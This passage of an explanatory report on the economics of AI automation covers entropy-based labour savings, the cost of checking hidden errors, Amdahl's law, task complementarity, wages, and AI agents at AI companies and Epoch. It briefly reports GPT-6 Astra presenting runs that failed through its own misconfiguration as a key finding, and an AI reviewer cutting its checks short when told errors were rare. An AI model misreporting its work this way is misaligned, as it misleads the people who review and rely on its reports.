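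For a task with 500 categories, they calculate that a small system would save 35% of the human labour. A system 20 times the size, trained on four times the data for five times as many steps, would save 75%. For a task with two categories, the same expansion would raise the saving only from 80% to 91%.

These percentages come from a measure of uncertainty called entropy. If the possibilities are equally likely, entropy is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one. A worker who sorts bolts into eight equally common types has to answer three such questions for each bolt. If an AI narrows the choice to two equally likely types, one question remains, so the AI has done two thirds of the work. In general,

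share of labour saved = (*H*task − *H*AI)/(*H*task − *H*required)

- *H*task is the uncertainty before anyone has looked at the case.
- *H*AI is the uncertainty that remains after the AI's answer.
- *H*required is the uncertainty that the job tolerates, estimated from workers' usual error rates.

If the AI alone reduces the uncertainty to the required level, the share is 1 and no person is needed. A job that tolerates more uncertainty has a higher *H*required, so a less accurate AI can do all of it.

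Laboratory experiments give some support to the assumption that work time follows entropy. People's reaction times rise in proportion to the entropy of the choice, a result known as the Hick–Hyman law. But those experiments involve very quick decisions. A radiologist whose AI has narrowed the possible diagnoses to two may still look over the whole scan, and so save less time than the formula predicts.

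To apply the model, the researchers combined official wage data with a survey. They recruited 3,778 people online who knew the work and asked them about visual tasks in 263 occupations, including how often workers get each task wrong. The final analysis used 420 tasks. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to estimate how many categories each task involved, and five researchers reviewed the estimates.

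The number of categories makes a large difference. If each industry shared its systems, AI could take over 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it without human help, because most of their visual tasks involve few categories. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks such as identifying species, but these involve more than 250 categories, so AI would take over about 6% of their time and people would have to finish every task.

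### One system per firm or one for everybody

The researchers measure automation as a share of "exposed" pay, meaning pay for visual work that AI could in principle do. The result depends almost entirely on how many users share a system:

| Who shares each system | Fully automated | AI's part of partly automated tasks | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in one occupation at one firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
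| Everyone in the US who does the task | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

The firm-level total of about 11% is less than half of Svanberg and colleagues' 23%, even though firms in the newer model have an extra option. The newer model assumes some higher costs, which probably explains part of the gap. In it, firms retrain their systems six times a year instead of once and build a separate classifier for every judgment within a task.

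The researchers conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation, but their own figures support this only weakly. When each firm builds its own systems, partial automation accounts for most of what AI does, but the usual outcome is no automation at all. When all firms share, full automation accounts for 96% of what AI does. Most of the change happens even when firms share only within their industry, since the automated share is already 96.7% with one system per industry group.

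In the simple model, too, pooling the work of many firms raises *N*, which makes a better machine worth buying and leaves a smaller share of cases to people.

The 0.4% refers only to visual work, so it does not mean the jobs disappear. A shared system could check all the ingredients and still leave a baker with the other 94% of the job. Krass reports that computer vision could profitably take over work that accounts for less than 4% of total US pay.

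Firms may also be slow to share a system. Svanberg and colleagues point out that one that finds broken bones on X-rays may not work for finding cancer on ultrasound scans. Suppliers have to persuade each customer to join, and even for ordinary business software, as few as one in five sales attempts succeed. Suppliers may also lack the data they need. One manufacturer wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside supplier was likely to have enough pictures of them. A general model that could compare the photograph with the manufacturer's catalogue might need fewer pictures, but somebody would still have to connect it to the catalogue and test it.

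### Whether accuracy stays expensive

In 2024 Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would replace specialised ones, partly because they expected progress to slow as training costs rose. In their projections, the cost of a system fell by 10% to 50% a year. The price of using general models has since fallen much faster.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the AI models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of five to ten each year. If *k* fell that fast in the simple model, a firm that left 10% of cases to people would leave them between 1% and 2% after two years.

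The cost curve may be getting flatter as well as lower. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. If the same happened in ordinary work, the extra cost of high accuracy would shrink, and there would be less reason to leave the last cases to people. One test is weak evidence for that, but it gives some reason to doubt that a steep cost curve will stay steep.

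These price falls help a firm only once some model can do its task well enough. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose three- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning for each answer. A firm with a task that only those models can do has to pay their prices or wait until a cheaper model can do it.

The model's price is also only part of the total cost. Brookings expects whichever cost falls most slowly, such as data or staff, to become the bottleneck. If a system's cost is half computing and half engineering, a tenfold fall in the price of computing reduces the total by only 45%. Engineering then makes up 91% of the remaining cost, so another tenfold fall in the price of computing would save little.

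Success rates are rising too, though a firm may need a higher rate than the average. Krass describes another study by some of the same MIT researchers, in which people with relevant experience graded AI's work on text-based tasks. The work was minimally acceptable in 47% to 73% of cases, depending on the type of job. If the trend continued, the rate for most such tasks would reach 80% to 95% by 2029. Even at 95%, someone would have to find and deal with the one result in 20 that fell short.

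### Mistakes that do not show

In the simple model, the machine detects the cases it can't handle, as a dishwasher does when it displays an error code. But when an AI copies the wrong figure from a contract, the result usually looks just like a correct answer.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 2% of them are wrong, and each error takes five minutes to fix. If the errors are obvious, people spend 100 minutes fixing the 20 wrong outputs. If the errors are hidden, someone has to check all 1,000 outputs. At one minute per output, checking and fixing take 1,100 minutes in total, even if the checker misses nothing.

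A more accurate AI does little to close the gap:

| Error rate | Human minutes if errors show | Human minutes if errors are hidden | Checking everything pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 1,100 | 55 minutes |
| 1% | 50 | 1,050 | 105 minutes |
| 0.1% | 5 | 1,005 | 1,005 minutes |

The last column compares checking with letting the errors through. With 20 errors, skipping the check saves 1,100 minutes, or 55 minutes per error. A firm that would lose an hour for each error should check at a 2% error rate but not at 1%. So as the AI improves, the firm will eventually decide it can stop checking, and all the checking will end at once.

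Until then, checking can cost more than everything else combined. Suppose that in the simple model's largest example, where *wN* is 1,000,000, somebody has to check everything the machine does, and each check costs a tenth as much as doing the case by hand. The lowest possible total rises from 20,000 to about 119,000. People do 11% of the original labour instead of 1%, and nine tenths of their work is checking.

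The partial-automation model leaves out this cost because it treats an AI as a full replacement once the AI is as accurate as a person. That is reasonable if the firm never checked the person's work either. It is less reasonable if the AI makes stranger mistakes than a person would, or if a worker would have asked for help with a doubtful case.

Claims about AI's speed can also leave out checking. When OpenAI announced *GDPval*, it reported that frontier models were roughly 100 times as fast as experts, but this counts only the time taken to produce a result, not to review it. The 12% saving for GPT-5 in *Counting the Bandages* accounts for both review and redone work.

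### Checking only some of the output

A firm can avoid checking everything if the AI indicates which answers are doubtful. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much this helps on six kinds of document work in financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund or screening names against a list. When a tool gave only answers, a reviewer couldn't tell which ones to check and so had to check them all.

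When Ahuja had the tools cite their sources and state how confident they were, a reviewer could check the least confident 49% of answers and skip the rest. In 17 of 20 tests, this left errors in no more than 1% of all answers. Having each tool check its own work as well reduced the share that needed review to 44%, but the work took 2.3 times as long as with the plain tool, and errors stayed within the 1% limit in only 16 tests.

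Reviewing 49% of the 1,000 outputs above would take 490 minutes instead of 1,000. But a 1% error limit would allow up to ten errors to remain, half of the original 20. The study is also small, and most of its documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones. When the tools summarised real filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones.

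*Counting the Bandages* works out when a firm should stop checking. In its model, an output contains an error with probability *q*, and a checker takes an average of *κ* minutes to find an error that is there. A repair costs *R* minutes, and a missed error costs *c*. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about *q*/*κ*, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

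*q* > *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

If an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with when missed, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. When the AI's error rate is above that, a careful worker checks until the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%. A better AI shortens the check, but the chance of a remaining error stays at 0.85% until the AI's own error rate is lower than that.

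The firm has to check outputs to learn whether an AI has passed the threshold. It would need to find 352 in a row without an error to be 95% confident. That is over a third of the work for a firm with 1,000 outputs but almost none of it for a firm with a million, so scale favours full automation here too. Even an AI with an error rate of 0.5%, which is low enough to leave unchecked, would pass this test only 17% of the time. A firm that switches to a new model may have to repeat the test.

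A reviewer that stops checking too early can look efficient. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment in which an AI reviewed briefs containing nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. Anyone timing the two reviews would have rated the careless one as more productive, though human reviewers might behave differently from the AI.

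In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy, because computing keeps getting cheaper while checking depends on human time. They also warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. But some checks need neither a person nor another AI. The scale under a self-checkout's bags can detect an unscanned tin, and software can run a test on a program in seconds. Where such checks exist, they reveal failures that would otherwise stay hidden, and people deal only with the alerts.

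Catalini and colleagues argue more convincingly that firms will find it profitable to use unchecked output when other people bear the harm. In the example from *Counting the Bandages*, a missed error wastes 600 minutes. If the firm loses only 60 of them and its customers lose the rest, the error rate below which it would stop checking rises to 5/50, or 10%. Counting everyone's time, checking saves time until the error rate is below 0.85%. Utah's liability rule for Nolla gives the company more reason to check, because it makes the company bear more of the cost of a bad prescription.

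## What happens to the value of the work that remains

If 15 minutes of a 60-minute task stay manual, no machine can make the whole task more than four times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that can run only partly in parallel. If a share *s* of the original time stays the same and the rest becomes *k* times as fast, then

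speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

With *s* = 0.25, a machine that is 10 times as fast cuts the hour-long task to 19.5 minutes, a speed-up of 3.1. A machine 100 times as fast raises the speed-up only to 3.9. Halving the manual work while keeping the slower machine would help more, cutting the task to 12 minutes, a speed-up of 5.

Each minute of manual work also becomes more productive. If a finished task is worth $60 and takes an hour by hand, the worker produces $1 of value a minute. If a machine instantly does all but 15 minutes of the work, the worker produces $4 a minute. Whether pay also rises depends largely on how many other people could do the remaining work and whether customers want four times as many finished tasks.

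The same limit can apply to a whole economy. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect growth, people whose tasks are automated move into the tasks that remain. This eases the bottleneck, but machine work still grows much faster than human work.

### When one bad task spoils the rest

Amdahl's law accounts for the time tasks take but not for how well they are done. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the quality of each task is multiplied together to give the quality of the result, so one bad task spoils the whole. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer first applied the name to this kind of production in 1993.

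Suppose a person has one hour for two tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Splitting the hour equally gives an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at quality *q*, the person can spend the whole hour on the other and reach a quality of 1, so output is *q*. A machine with a quality of 0.3 therefore raises output from 0.25 to 0.3, even though the person did the same task at a quality of 0.5.

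This is the smallest case of Gans and Goldfarb's model. Imas explains the model's equations in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* In the full model, a job has *n* tasks, and the firm can rent a machine of fixed quality for a fixed price per task. The rent means a machine has to be better to be worth using. If an output of 1 is worth $100, a machine with a quality of 0.4 adds $15, so the firm should pay no more than $15 for it.

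The machine must also be better the more of the job it takes over. In a job with ten equal tasks, a machine that takes over one of them raises output if it is at least 39% as good as the person was. If it takes over five, it must be 50% as good, and if it takes over nine, 77%. If it takes over all ten, it must be as good as the person, because nobody is left to use the saved time.

Firms may also automate several tasks at once or none at all. Suppose a worker has an hour for three tasks, a perfect result is worth $1,000, and a machine with a quality of 0.8 costs $200 per task:

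| Tasks the machine does | Quality of the result | Value | Value after rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | $37 | $37 |
| One | 0.20 | $200 | $0 |
| Two | 0.64 | $640 | $240 |
| Three | 0.51 | $512 | −$88 |

Automating one task makes the firm worse off, but automating two makes it much better off. If the machine improved gradually, the firm would do every task by hand until quality reached about 0.66, then automate two at once. Automating the third as well would save the worker's wage but cost the firm $328.

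With two tasks automated, the worker's hour brings in $240 after rent instead of $37, so the firm can afford to pay more. Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can therefore rise under partial automation. They also conclude that when a job's tasks depend on each other, the usual "exposure" scores, which add up how much of the job AI could do, overstate how many workers AI would displace.

Their argument applies best to work that improves when people spend more time on it. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents may give better advice after a second hour with the client, but a restaurant worker who spends twice as long loading plates into a rack does not get them any cleaner.

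There is little evidence on how strongly tasks depend on each other. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains*, a newsletter from a company that sells workforce assessments, cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points if tasks complement each other, and to 0.6 after an adjustment for AI's failures. Anthropic assumed the complementarity to get the lower figures, so they can't confirm the O-ring theory, although the newsletter calls them an empirical confirmation of it.

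### Jobs with few tasks

A job with many tasks is harder to automate completely. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job disappears only when machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do a share *β* of all tasks, and tasks are spread over jobs at random, the probability that they can do all *τ* core tasks of a job is *β* to the power *τ*. At *β* = 0.9, that is 81% for a job with two core tasks and 12% for one with 20. Automation is probably spread less evenly across real jobs, because tasks in the same job tend to be similar, so a machine that can do one can often do another.

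Imas adds that firms have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks. If a firm spends $10 million connecting a system that automates one task, it gains far more when that was the job's last manual task, because it no longer has to pay the wage, than when 19 other tasks remain. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, whose exposure scores are higher. But drivers also inspect their trucks and secure loads, so trucking may be less simple than this argument assumes.

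By the same logic, a job with many tasks could disappear abruptly. A reader commented under Imas's article that workers in such jobs become "more and more valuable" until suddenly they are not. A firm might invest little in automating a job until outside suppliers can do 19 of its 20 tasks, and then have a strong reason to automate the last one.

### When machines can do every part

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task with two essential sub-tasks. If machines can do only one of them (partial automation), adding machines increases demand for people and makes their scarce work more valuable. Labour's share of income rises towards 100%, but growth eventually stops unless people become more numerous or more productive. If machines can do both (full automation), growth continues, but demand for people falls and labour's share drops towards zero.

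Labour's share falls because the machine's price limits the wage. Suppose a person handles ten cases an hour. While no machine can do the work, the firm may pay as much as the cases are worth to it. Once a machine can handle a case for $3, the firm has no reason to pay a person more than $30 an hour. If the machine's price drops to 30 cents a case, the limit falls to $3 an hour.

Growiec's examples are less convincing than the model. One compares Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, with the photo-sharing service Instagram, which was founded by a team of 15. But Kodak made cameras and film, and the people who make today's cameras work for phone manufacturers, not for Instagram. Growiec also overlooks Amazon's warehouse workers and drivers when saying that the company puts a book in a customer's hand without any human input.

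Growiec replies to Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks restore demand for labour only if machines cannot do them from the start. We can safely assume that a narrow machine such as a dishwasher cannot, but general-purpose AI may learn a new task about as soon as people do.

Pay may suffer before full automation arrives. Joshua Gans, one of the economists behind the O-ring model, writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that automation's effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible, because the firm then has a better alternative to the worker. *Robots or Workers* includes the threat of automation in a model of the wider economy, where it strengthens firms in wage negotiations and holds back pay rises during booms, but also raises employment.

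### One check for several steps

An AI can also take over a step that a person would do faster. The step described earlier from the model by Demirer and colleagues takes six minutes by hand and an expected 11.7 minutes with an AI that succeeds three times in ten. In their full example, the step before it takes 25 minutes by hand, and the AI gets it right 95% of the time. The step after it takes eight minutes by hand, or four minutes per attempt to prompt the AI and verify its work, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time.

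If the worker does the first two steps by hand and uses the AI for the last, the expected time is 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three and the worker checks only the final result, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The AI needs almost four attempts on average, but each takes the worker only four minutes. Doing the middle step by hand would interrupt the AI's sequence and add another point where somebody has to work or check.

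This depends on whether the worker can tell from the final result that an earlier step went wrong. About 74% of attempts in the example fail. If the worker overlooked one failure in ten, more than a fifth of the results they accepted would be wrong.

The order of the steps also affects whether AI saves time. In another example from the same paper, a job has two steps that suit AI and two that do not. If the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest, at 28 minutes. Putting the two suitable steps next to each other lets the AI do both with one check, which cuts the job to 24.2 minutes.

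To see whether real work follows this pattern, Demirer and colleagues used 2025 data on the tasks people gave Anthropic's AI model Claude. They matched these to the tasks in 872 occupations and to 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had documented in order. The occupation data doesn't put tasks in order, so they had a language model suggest an order.

Steps done with AI were next to each other more often than chance would produce, but chains of consecutive AI steps were short, averaging 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the documented processes. In the occupations, a step was four to six percentage points more likely to involve AI if an adjacent step did, after controls for the type of work. Scattering of steps was associated with less use of AI in the documented processes, but the effect in the occupations was too small to detect. These results are associations. They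 also describe early use of AI, so chains may well be longer now.

A worker who does two tasks needs the skills for both, and the firm pays for both skills even while the worker is using only one. Splitting the tasks between specialists avoids this, but each specialist then has to hand work over to the next. In a three-task example, Demirer and colleagues calculate that three specialists would cost 9 units if handovers took no time and 18.5 if they did. Having one person do the first two tasks and another do the third would cost 18.

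AI can make jobs broader, because a worker needs less skill to check a task than to do it. It can also make them narrower, for instance by writing the notes the next worker needs. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no prediction either way. Gans is more specific in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, where a machine with standard connections to the rest of the work tends to split a job, and one that needs its operator's knowledge of the case tends to widen it.

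### Whether the expert part is left

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers, but their pay moved in opposite directions. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) attribute the difference to the tasks each group kept. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving that requires training, while inventory clerks lost price calculations and record-keeping but kept the counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do.

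| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

As the accounting clerks' work came to require more expertise, fewer people qualified for it, so pay rose and employment fell. More people could do the inventory clerks' work, so pay fell and employment rose. Both pay changes are adjusted for inflation.

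Two occupations are weak evidence, since the growth of large warehouses could also explain the number of inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson therefore compared official task descriptions for 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They treated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong to one field, such as engineering or plumbing. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers, while those that lost expert tasks tended to lose pay and gain workers. The number of tasks had a separate effect, as occupations that gained tasks also gained workers.

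The data cannot fully distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that employment fell because accounting clerks became more productive and firms needed only so much accounting. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to lower prices, but they acknowledge that it is plausible.

Computers mostly took over routine work. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* reports that 64.5% of the removed tasks were routine, while 75.6% of the added ones were abstract. AI may remove more of the expert work. According to The Scaffold, Anthropic found in January 2026 that the work left after removing the tasks AI covers would need less education on average. Technical writers, for example, would no longer decide what needs revising but would still draw sketches.

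That exercise assumes that people stop doing every task they use AI for, but many still have to check the result. Checking a technical revision can take as much expertise as writing it. When it does, the technical writer's job still requires expertise even after AI does the drafting.

### Scarce skills and growing demand

A bottleneck raises wages only if few people can do the remaining work and demand for the finished product grows. Loading is the bottleneck in a restaurant's dishwashing, but almost anyone can learn to do it, so a worker who asks for much more money is easy to replace.

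Demand determines how many workers are needed. Suppose each worker becomes four times as productive, labour is the only cost, and competition brings the price down to a quarter. The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price:

| Elasticity of demand | Sales compared with before | Workers compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | Half |
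| 1 | 4 times | The same |
| 1.5 | 8 times | Twice |

Pay can still rise in the first row if the job now requires a rare skill, as happened with accounting clerks, and it can fall in the last row if the job has become easier to enter.

The share of a job's tasks that a technology affects also matters. In a model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), demand for an occupation generally falls as machines improve at its tasks on average. If the improvement is concentrated in a few tasks, demand falls less and may rise, because workers shift their time to the other tasks. For example, a tool that files expense reports leaves academic economists more time for research, whereas automatic switching replaced nearly everything a telephone operator did.

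### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bank tellers are the usual example of workers who kept their jobs after a machine took over their main task. The economist James Bessen reports in Kiosk Marketplace that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

These figures alone imply that urban teller jobs fell by about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Nationally, the number of tellers held steady or rose slightly as cash machines spread, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The United States was also relaxing its limits on bank branches in those years, which gave banks another reason to expand.

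Bessen argues that the tellers' remaining work also became more valuable, which is close to Gans and Goldfarb's argument. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them financial products. But this change did not make tellers well paid. Their median pay was $43,030 in 2025, 16% below the median for all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. The job typically requires a high school diploma and short training, so many people could do it. One year's pay cannot show whether tellers would have earned less without cash machines.

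The number of tellers later fell sharply. Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a University of Michigan case study, puts it at about 600,000 in 2010. By 2025 it was 339,200, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further 13% fall by 2035. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a smaller fall of nearly 30% since 2010, which implies a lower starting figure. It also reports that job advertisements have dropped by almost two thirds.

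The later fall came mainly from phones and online banking. The Richmond Fed (2025), a regional arm of the US central bank, found that many depositors no longer needed a local bank once they could use these services, and branch closures spiked. No machine had to take over the tellers' remaining work, such as getting to know small-business owners, for it to lose much of its value, because customers stopped visiting.

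A task can therefore disappear even though machines can't do it. The bureau also expects machines to take over more of the work tellers still do. Newer cash machines can issue debit cards, and video links let one teller serve customers at several branches.

### Machines that are only slightly cheaper

Restrepo (2023) explains in *Automation* that a machine removes jobs in the tasks it takes over but also lowers costs, which can create demand for labour elsewhere. Cash machines, for example, lowered the cost of a branch enough for banks to open more. The technologies that Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" remove jobs without lowering costs enough for this kind of expansion.

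The hypothetical shop with self-checkout employed one attendant instead of two cashiers but saved only about 4 cents on a $20 basket. Even if it passed the whole saving on to customers, prices would fall by 0.2%. With a price elasticity of demand of 1, sales would rise by about 0.2%, far too little to bring back the second cashier.

A machine can save a firm money while making the economy less efficient. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms tend to automate tasks that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, and a machine does the same work for $25 an hour. If the firm switches to the machine, it saves $5 an hour and the worker loses $10. The economy loses $5 an hour overall, because the machine costs $25 and frees a worker whose time is worth only $20 elsewhere.

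*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) is more optimistic. It estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as workers' share of national income fell, because total income would grow enough to outweigh the smaller share. The estimate assumes a competitive economy, so it leaves out the above-market pay in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

*Resolving the automation paradox* also acknowledges that wages could fall in some sectors and inequality could rise. If nine workers' pay rises from $20 to $22 an hour while a tenth loses a $20 job and takes one at $10, their average pay still rises to $20.80.

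## AI agents: who supplies the task and checks the result

Forecasts of AI's effect on wages depend on which steps AI leaves to people. Companies have measured this most closely in software, especially in AI development, where engineers now hand whole tasks to AI agents. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task with little instruction along the way. To fix a bug, for example, it might read a company's code, change it, run tests and try again if the tests fail.

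### One software task

Suppose a small hotel's website shows some guests the wrong arrival date, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it.

Loading means stating the goal and giving the agent access and context. The engineer describes the fault, explains what guests in other time zones should see, and gives the agent access to the code and a copy of the booking records. The agent may also need to know something nobody has written down, such as that the hotel's accountant relies on the old date format. A researcher at Epoch AI found the same obstacle when listing why AI had not written various emails received over the past year. For example, an AI didn't know whether the researcher wanted a particular job, or what two people had said in an earlier conversation.

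An exception might be a missing password, a fix that keeps failing its tests, or a question the agent can't answer, such as whether to correct bookings that guests have already made. To check the result, the engineer reads the changed code and tries some dates near midnight. Automatic tests can do part of this if somebody has written them for the right things. Maintenance includes updating the standing instructions that agents read before each task, removing access they no longer need, and testing each new model.

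The formula for human minutes per use, *L* + *pE* + *cK* + *M*/*n*, also applies to AI agents. Suppose the fix would take an engineer two hours by hand. With an agent, the engineer spends 10 minutes briefing it and 15 minutes checking the result. One task in four needs 20 minutes of help, and upkeep takes an hour a month, spread over 40 tasks. The total is 10 + 0.25 × 20 + 15 + 60/40 = 31.5 minutes.

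Checking takes nearly half of that time, whereas loading and unloading took 90% of the time in the household that did not rinse its dishes. The engineer can also start another task while the agent works, and so could finish about 15 such fixes in an eight-hour day, compared with four by hand.

### What agents finished unaided in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) describes how agents are speeding up the company's own research. In October, the agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

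Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving complex code for running finished models.

To see what these rates mean for the person who hands over the work, suppose each task takes three hours by hand. The researcher spends 25 minutes briefing the agent and judging the result, and redoes every failed task from scratch:

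| Work given to the agent | Success rate | Human minutes per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 164 | 9% |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 122 | 32% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 63 | 65% |
| Code for running models | 25% | 160 | 11% |

Assuming that a person must redo everything is again pessimistic, because a short correction can often rescue a failing attempt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

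Some of the improvement since March may also have come from the researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. Dishwasher owners similarly get better results when they stop putting wooden spoons in the machine.

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into research and engineering, and engineering includes overseeing training as well as writing code.

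Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a broader measure of how much of this work AI does. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. In February the figure was under 1%. The Rundown AI explains that leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the 26% includes some human work. The measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

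### From more code to more research

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled the staff's total output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, according to The Decoder. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that the company's best model at the time had quadrupled their output, and Anthropic suspects the true figure is a bit lower. The Decoder also reports that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

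Amdahl's law shows how much of the job's time coding must have taken for these estimates to hold. Making coding eight times as fast, with nothing else changed, makes the whole job twice as fast only if coding used to take 57% of the time, and four times as fast only if it took 86%.

A separate estimate, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is based on the models that the research produced. Their measured rate of improvement on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

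### The queue for review

Human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers now have little time to supervise their agents' work. In October, the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent the whole workday briefing, helping and checking them would have about 10 minutes for each hour of agent running time. That may be plenty for an agent that monitors a training run all night, but it is very little for one that spends the hour writing new code. Running time also doesn't measure quality, and researchers in OpenAI's interviews complained of "AI slop", meaning careless or low-quality output.

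The agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, or about $550,000 over a 230-day working year. That makes rerunning an agent until something works less attractive, though OpenAI presumably pays less.

AI-generated mathematics can require a lot of checking, and software can take over that work. On 6 October OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. The Rundown AI expects that laboratories may face a similar burden as agents propose more improvements to AI.

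But many of OpenAI's proofs also came in a formal version in which a program can check every step. The mathematician then only has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. The hotel's engineer has no check this complete, because a program can confirm that the site passes its tests but not that the tests cover everything the hotel cares about.

### Work outside the AI companies

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its staff's work by giving six of them 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. They count that as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person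 had submitted it. Somebody would still have to find and fix each mistake.

Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

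The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. Newer models have not closed the gap. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

These scores may understate progress, though. Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task that AI masters, its average score can stay low even as people do less of the work.

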